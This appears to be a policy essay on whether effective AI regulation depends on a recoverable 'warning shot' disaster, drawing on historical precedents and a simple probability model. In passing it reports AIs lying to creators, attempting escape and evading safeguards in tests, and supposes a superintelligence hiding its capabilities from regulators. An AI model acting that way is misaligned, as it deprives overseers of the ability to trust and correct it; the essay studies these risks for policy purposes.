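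An expiry date can also end a rule that has wide support. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate and it lapsed. Expiry dates seem best suited to powers that a government gives itself in an emergency, since it should have to justify keeping them. They are riskier for limits on an industry, because the industry can escape the limits by delaying their renewal.

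Scheduled review avoids that danger because the rule stays in force. Awrey and Judge (2024) propose that Congress convene a commission every ten years to look for new threats in finance and suggest reforms. Experts would then work before a crisis, under less pressure, and would address the wider risk directly. But Congress could ignore the report, and ten years is a long time in a field that changes quickly. Even the more frequent reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety did not prevent the failures at Fukushima.

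Rules written after a disaster can also become outdated, which governments can address by making them adjustable. *Addressing the Regulatory Sine Curve* (2013) criticises Congress for writing financial rules as if they would always be right, then relaxing and revising them at great cost. The Montreal Protocol avoided this by letting its members vote to tighten limits.

Few governments will accept such a vote when the stakes are high. The international whaling convention also lets members change its limits by a three-quarters vote, but any country that objects in time is exempt. Norway objected to the members' 1982 vote to stop commercial whaling and still hunts whales commercially. Japan left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries could afford each tightening because substitutes were available, and trade restrictions would have hurt any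 country that left.

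## How far optimism about governing AI depends on a disaster

Khaama Press reports that Hinton thinks people may still be able to keep control of AI if governments and companies make a substantial effort, and that an AI "Chernobyl" may be enough to get their attention. Many optimists reason this way, so their belief that governments can bring advanced AI under effective rules in time depends partly on a disaster that has not happened.

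The argument has three steps. First, a visible AI disaster happens while people can still correct course. Governments then adopt binding rules because of it. Finally, those rules reduce the risk from advanced AI as well as addressing the cause of that disaster.

A disaster would help only if the world could recover from it. In his Guardian interview, which 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) quotes, Hinton said the world would recover from the event he had in mind. An unrecoverable disaster would alarm people just as much, but the alarm would come too late to help.

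### The arithmetic

Effective rules could also arrive without a disaster, so the total chance is the sum of two routes:

*Chance of effective rules = (D × R × F) + ((1 − D) × N)*

D is the chance of a visible disaster while people can still correct course. R is the chance that binding rules follow such a disaster, and F is the chance that those rules fit. N is the chance of effective rules if no such disaster happens.

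Suppose D is 50 percent, R is 60 percent, F is 40 percent and N is 10 percent. These numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. The route through disaster contributes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 12 percent. The route without one contributes 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent. The total is 17 percent, and about 70 percent of that comes from the disaster route.

That share overstates what the disaster adds, because governments might have adopted good rules anyway in some of the futures where a disaster happens. A better test is to recalculate the chance with D set to zero. In this example it falls from 17 percent to 10 percent, so about 40 percent of the optimism depends on the disaster.

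With these starting numbers, adding ten percentage points to N raises the total most, by 5 points, compared with 3 for F, 2 for R and 1.4 for D. Other starting numbers would give a different order, but a disaster always lowers the chance of effective rules if R × F is smaller than N. That could happen if governments react with bad rules or by speeding up AI development.

The four numbers also affect one another. A bigger disaster makes a government more likely to respond but, as Covid did, leaves it less able to think the response through.

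### What the forecasts measure

In October 2026 many people in the AI industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months (*AI companies plot "the day after"*, 2026, reprinted by Ya Libnan). In their planning, the companies considered the most likely event to be a cyberattack that shut down financial services, internet access, power or water. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

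According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), 272 researchers in a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland estimated a 12 percent chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030.

Neither forecast measures D, which covers only disasters that are large enough to change the law, small enough to recover from, and recognised as caused by AI. A "major event" could be too small to change any law, while a "catastrophic outcome" could be too large to recover from. The reference to "many people" in an industry is also not a survey result.

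### Four candidate disasters

AI safety researchers have a longer checklist for judging a possible warning shot. The event has to be likely, come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. People have to believe that AI caused it, and it has to turn them against further AI development instead of making them want more. A workable policy has to be ready, with influential people supporting it. The researchers applied most of this checklist to several candidates and concluded that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response.

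The table puts four candidates through the three steps of the argument. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Disaster | Could people still correct course? | Would binding rules follow? | Would the rules fit the risk from advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long power or banking outage | Probably | Probably | Poorly, if they cover only utilities and banks |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Doubtful if it is severe | Probably for biology, less likely for AI | Partly, if investigators can show what AI contributed |
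| Military accident | Yes, unless it starts a war | Unlikely between rival powers | Poorly, since they would cover only weapons |
| Visible loss of control | Only if people can still stop the system | Probably, if people are hurt | Best of the four |

Hinton and the companies mostly have in mind a long outage, which would certainly get attention. But earlier outages led to rules for the companies that failed or were attacked. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, partly because a software fault had silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room. Two years later Congress made reliability standards compulsory for companies that run the grid. In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which then shut down its fuel pipeline to the American East Coast for several days. Within three weeks the government ordered pipeline operators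 to report cyberattacks. Both measures were reasonable, but similar ones after an AI-enabled blackout would let AI developers carry on as before.

Blame for a cyberattack can also be hard to assign. Ya Libnan describes a recent campaign in which a hacker allegedly used DeepSeek and other Chinese models to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. He also asked Claude Code, an Anthropic product, for help finding places to sell the data. A legislator could reasonably blame the hacker, the banks' security or any of the AI companies.

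When Axios asked AI leaders about their greatest private fear, almost all of them named a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop, though the report does not present this as likely. Attribution would be even harder than it was for Covid, because investigators would have to show that someone made the pathogen and that AI had been essential to making it. An AI company's records might reveal this, but only if the company had kept them and the attacker had not used an open-weight model on a private computer.

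The American anthrax attacks of 2001, in which someone mailed spores to politicians and journalists and killed five people, are a discouraging precedent. The FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory who had just killed himself, and some scientists still doubt the case. Meanwhile, the government spent billions of dollars on biodefence, and many more people began working with dangerous pathogens. If the FBI was right, the response gave more people the kind of access that had made the attacks possible.

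Military accidents have mostly led to changes within one country's armed forces. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles and killed three airmen. The American military changed how it used the system, but no treaty limits on automated weapons followed. A crisis between nuclear powers might produce more. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led within eight months to a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, which was useful but did not limit any weapons.

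In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, describes the obstacles to stronger governance. He writes that UN experts have met since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons, but the countries most able to deploy them have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. Many governments have also quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of these weapons because they support its cause.

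A visible loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it, would be most directly relevant to the risk from advanced AI. It also has the worst timing problem. An event that operators bring under control within days may look like one company's mistake, as the break-in at Hugging Face did to some people, while rules are no use after an event they never bring under control. People who expect a useful warning and people who don't disagree mainly about how many events could fall between these two extremes.

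### Yudkowsky and Soares on the wrong lesson

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think very few disasters could warn people about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. In an online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last moment. A disaster that people survive would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people would probably draw conclusions about weaker systems rather than about superintelligence.

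They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, so they had to build better defences as fast as possible. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have noticed. Either way, they would be using the disaster to justify building more powerful AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the danger grows visibly. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. It occasionally attempts something alarming in a laboratory, and experts argue about whether it was only playing a role. Later attempts are more competent but less newsworthy. They recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in tests, and there was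 little reaction.

Their other argument is that AI developers cannot learn from failure the way NASA's engineers did after a fire killed three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967. The engineers traced the fire to probable causes, including a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and changed the spacecraft. AI developers cannot trace bad behaviour to its source in this way, and instead retrain a model until the behaviour becomes rare.

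The claim about learning is the strongest of these, but a government can make some useful rules without knowing what went on inside a model. It can require companies to isolate their tests, limit what agents can reach, or stop training until they can explain a failure. After Chernobyl, governments adopted early-warning rules when they had only a partial explanation of the explosion.

The history of drug regulation also offers a counterexample to the claim that the lessons from a disaster with weaker AI would be the wrong ones. The 1938 law followed deaths from a simple poison, but it covered new drugs in general, so it applied to thalidomide too. A disaster with a fairly weak AI could similarly lead to a licensing system that covered stronger ones. Still, regulators would have to recognise a dangerous system in testing, and a superintelligent one might hide what it could do.

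Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe how a poorly aimed response to a disaster could help. After September 11, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that even after Covid, research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing largely unfettered as of August 2025. The American funding ban of July 2026 has since weakened that example.

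### Whether the public has to be ready

Campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that a disaster persuades only people who already have some idea of what it would mean. Suppose an AI system managing hospital equipment causes deaths in several cities. One hospital blames the power supply, another blames a faulty update, and their lawyers suggest explanations that suit their clients. By the time investigators find the common cause, much of the public has decided that it was an accident and lost interest. The next such event shocks people less because it is familiar. On this view, campaigners should persuade people with the evidence already available, whether or not a disaster is coming.

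Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes suggests that preparation matters, but that a few prepared people may be enough. Seismologists and engineers got laws passed after earthquakes without first teaching most Californians about building codes. Few Americans in 1962 understood drug testing, but a reporter and a senator's staff told them what thalidomide had done and why it mattered. Officials, journalists and investigators who can quickly explain an event would probably help more than a campaign to educate everyone. Broad public understanding becomes more important later, when companies dispute the explanation and the costs.

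### Alarm that speeds up development

A shock might also persuade governments that AI is too powerful to leave to anyone else. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It hurt nobody, but it suggested that Soviet rockets could reach American cities. The United States responded by competing rather than by seeking to limit both countries' rockets. Within a year it had created NASA and begun spending heavily on science education.

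AI safety researchers who doubt the value of warning shots also think one could do harm. The most careful countries and companies might accept limits first and lose ground to reckless ones. Frightened officials make worse decisions about complicated subjects and can lock in bad rules. A government might ban private development and build the same systems itself. Their underlying point is that a good outcome requires many separate decisions to go right, while a disaster mainly makes people more afraid.

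Sputnik demonstrated a capability, which tends to make a technology attractive. A disaster with victims might have the opposite effect, but that depends on who is to blame. If a rival country used AI agents to shut down American banks, Congress would probably pay for better agents. An accident at an American laboratory would give Congress more reason to restrict them. Governments can also fund and restrict technology at the same time. After Covid, they put money into vaccines, and some also tightened the rules on risky experiments.

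### Preparing treaties and powers in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues see the poor record of responses to crises as a reason to prepare for one, and recommend that governments draft treaties now and keep them ready. Negotiators would agree on the purpose, the main duties and, in general terms, how to check compliance. They would write the rest in sections that could be combined to suit the crisis. They would also agree on "red lines", levels or types of AI risk that governments consider unacceptable. If someone crossed one, for example by using AI to design a biological weapon, the countries involved would have to follow an agreed procedure.

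Governments would also give themselves domestic emergency powers to demand data from companies and impose temporary restrictions. These powers would take effect automatically under conditions set in advance, with courts and public scrutiny to prevent abuse. National AI safety institutes, which now mostly do research and testing, would get a formal role in crisis response. Allied countries would form joint teams of technical experts to investigate who or what was responsible for a crisis. Officials in rival countries would have private channels to talk, and middle powers such as Singapore and Switzerland could host negotiations.

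Joint investigations would suit the hospital example well, since somebody needs to compare the hospitals' different explanations. These measures would raise both R and F in the arithmetic. They would not help if the disaster came too late, and they may not change what rival governments want. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Kigali Amendment as proof that a ready draft can speed up an agreement, but no crisis led to that amendment, and governments still took seven years to agree on it.

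Soviet and American experts had helped write the guidelines behind the nuclear warning treaty of 1986, an advantage that a draft AI treaty could easily lack. If Europeans write an AI treaty by themselves, they may find after a disaster that neither the United States nor China supports it.

Defining an emergency in advance is also hard. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed an eight-part test for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried it on ten cases. Five cases qualified for a full response and two for an alert, including one in which an autonomous agent pursued its own strategy. The other three qualified for neither. One was an alleged plot, which did no harm, to use the poison ricin. Another was a case of military targeting, which was excluded because the researchers had kept the military exemptions in existing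 rules. A government that relied on automatic triggers like these would have no emergency powers after a military accident.

Companies are preparing too. According to Ya Libnan, executives know that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to shape the laws American leaders would turn to after a first catastrophe, mainly by trying to educate members of Congress. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators think the companies want to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it has called for regulation for several years.

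AI companies know more about their systems than legislators do, so some of their proposals may be good. But in 1962 the drug industry helped prepare an alternative bill that left out the patent provisions it disliked most, and those provisions did not become law. If AI companies have the only finished draft of the rules after a disaster, binding rules may come sooner but address the risk less well.

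### The route without a disaster

Some people in AI safety think governments could act in time without a disaster. They argue that thalidomide and oil spills are misleading comparisons, because legislators' own lives were not at stake and they could wait for the harm before acting. If legislators came to believe that a single AI accident could kill everyone, they would take it as seriously as a possible war. On this view, the obstacle is that most legislators have not paid attention, and job losses or warnings from insiders could change that without any deaths.

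Supporters of this view cite nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had exploded one. But a government can fully understand a danger and still fear a rival more. The governments that understood the bomb's power built it, largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. In 1946, after Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed international control of atomic energy. They could not agree on inspections or on whether the Americans should give up their bombs before or after controls were in place.

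The events of September 2026 partly tested this idea. According to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026), within about ten days an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, reports spread of AI agents evading safeguards, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI called for slower development. Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said slowing down would only help China. By December the warnings had helped produce voluntary promises but no federal law.

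Promises are fragile because a company that pauses alone risks falling behind. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had paused some development over safety concerns, and they resumed after adding safeguards.

Other legislatures have passed binding laws before any AI catastrophe. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, three years after the European Commission proposed it, and California passed its law on frontier AI in 2025. These laws show that N is above zero for rules of some kind, but they are weaker evidence for effective rules. Wilkinson and colleagues note that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the European requirements for the models that other AI products depend on. Gomez and colleagues find that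 both laws mostly require companies to report an incident only after it has done harm. In California, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and by then the thief could have made any number of copies.

A shock also played some part in the European law. Chesterman describes hurried efforts to add generative AI to it after the release of ChatGPT. The release harmed hardly anyone at the time, but it showed legislators what the technology could do.

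Governments also adopted two well-known treaties before any disaster. In 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, suspends disputes over territory, and lets each of the original members inspect any station at any time. The worst clash before the treaty was in 1952, when Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British landing party. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon. An American nuclear test in space damaged several satellites in 1962, but nobody died.

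Both treaties ban things that governments did not much want to do. Only whalers at sea were making money in Antarctica, and missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate than bombs in orbit. Frontier AI already earns companies billions of dollars, and governments see it as a source of military power. The treaties are poor precedents for limiting AI development, but better ones for banning uses that no major power needs yet. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed without the prompt of an accident that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, though their statement was not binding.

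Genetic engineering is a closer comparison because the researchers wanted to go on. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss safeguards, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines, although no one had fallen ill. But most of the researchers depended on public grants, so the government could easily enforce the guidelines, and the pause cost them little money. AI companies, by contrast, depend on private investors who expect rapid growth.

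Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions "requires crisis", citing the United Nations after the Second World War and the International Atomic Energy Agency after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Antarctic and space treaties are consistent with this, since neither set up an organisation with power over its members. Governments can probably agree to some narrow bans on AI without a disaster, but it would be much harder for them to create an international body that could inspect AI companies and stop dangerous training.

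### Hoping for a disaster

Some people who worry about AI say privately that they hope for a warning shot. They would be right to prefer a disaster that killed thousands if the only alternative were a later one that killed everyone, but nobody faces that choice. In the invented example, making a disaster ten percentage points more likely raised the chance of effective rules by 1.4 points, while the disaster would certainly harm its victims. If the chance of a disaster leading to effective rules were below 10 percent, instead of the 24 percent in the example, a disaster would make such rules less likely.

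People who hope for a warning may also be slower to fix a weakness, or may exaggerate an accident to make it more useful. When the anonymous executive whom Russell described calls a disaster the best case, he is partly describing his own plans, not just making a forecast as an outsider would, because his own company might cause the disaster and he could do something to prevent it.

Safety engineers face a version of this problem even if they don't hope for a disaster. When they quietly fix a dangerous fault, they prevent harm but also remove evidence that might have persuaded a legislator to act. The best solution is to fix the fault and publish what happened. Gomez and colleagues point out that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Regulators can learn a lot from such reports without anyone dying. But near misses move politicians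 less than deaths do, as the response to the Hugging Face break-in suggests, so publishing them would do more to help regulators write better rules than to help them get the power to impose them.

### Waiting for one

Expecting a disaster could also weaken people's will to act now. A legislator who thinks nothing can pass before one has little reason to work on a bill, and a campaigner may save money and allies until they can make a difference. If enough people reason this way, nothing passes, which seems to prove them right. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly complain that people can treat any alarm, including their own book, as an excuse to wait for the next one. There is little direct evidence of how large this effect is. The executives in Ya Libnan's account seem to put more effort into the laws that would follow a catastrophe than into passing a law beforehand, though they may be right that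 Congress won't act before then.

Preparation can hide the same delay. Wilkinson and colleagues would prefer governments to agree before a crisis, and call their whole approach "explicitly second-best". They think drafting treaties early has the advantage of letting governments show commitment while leaving enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until later. But an agreement is most likely to fail on these questions, and postponing them lets a government take credit for a text that commits it to nothing. WHO's members did much the same when they postponed the annex to the Pandemic Agreement.

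One way to tell useful preparation from delay is to ask whether it would do any good if no disaster came. An AI safety institute with the staff and legal power to inspect companies would be useful from its first day, and so would a duty to report near misses. A draft treaty that leaves out who pays and who inspects would be useless until a disaster happened, and even then governments would have to settle those questions during the emergency.
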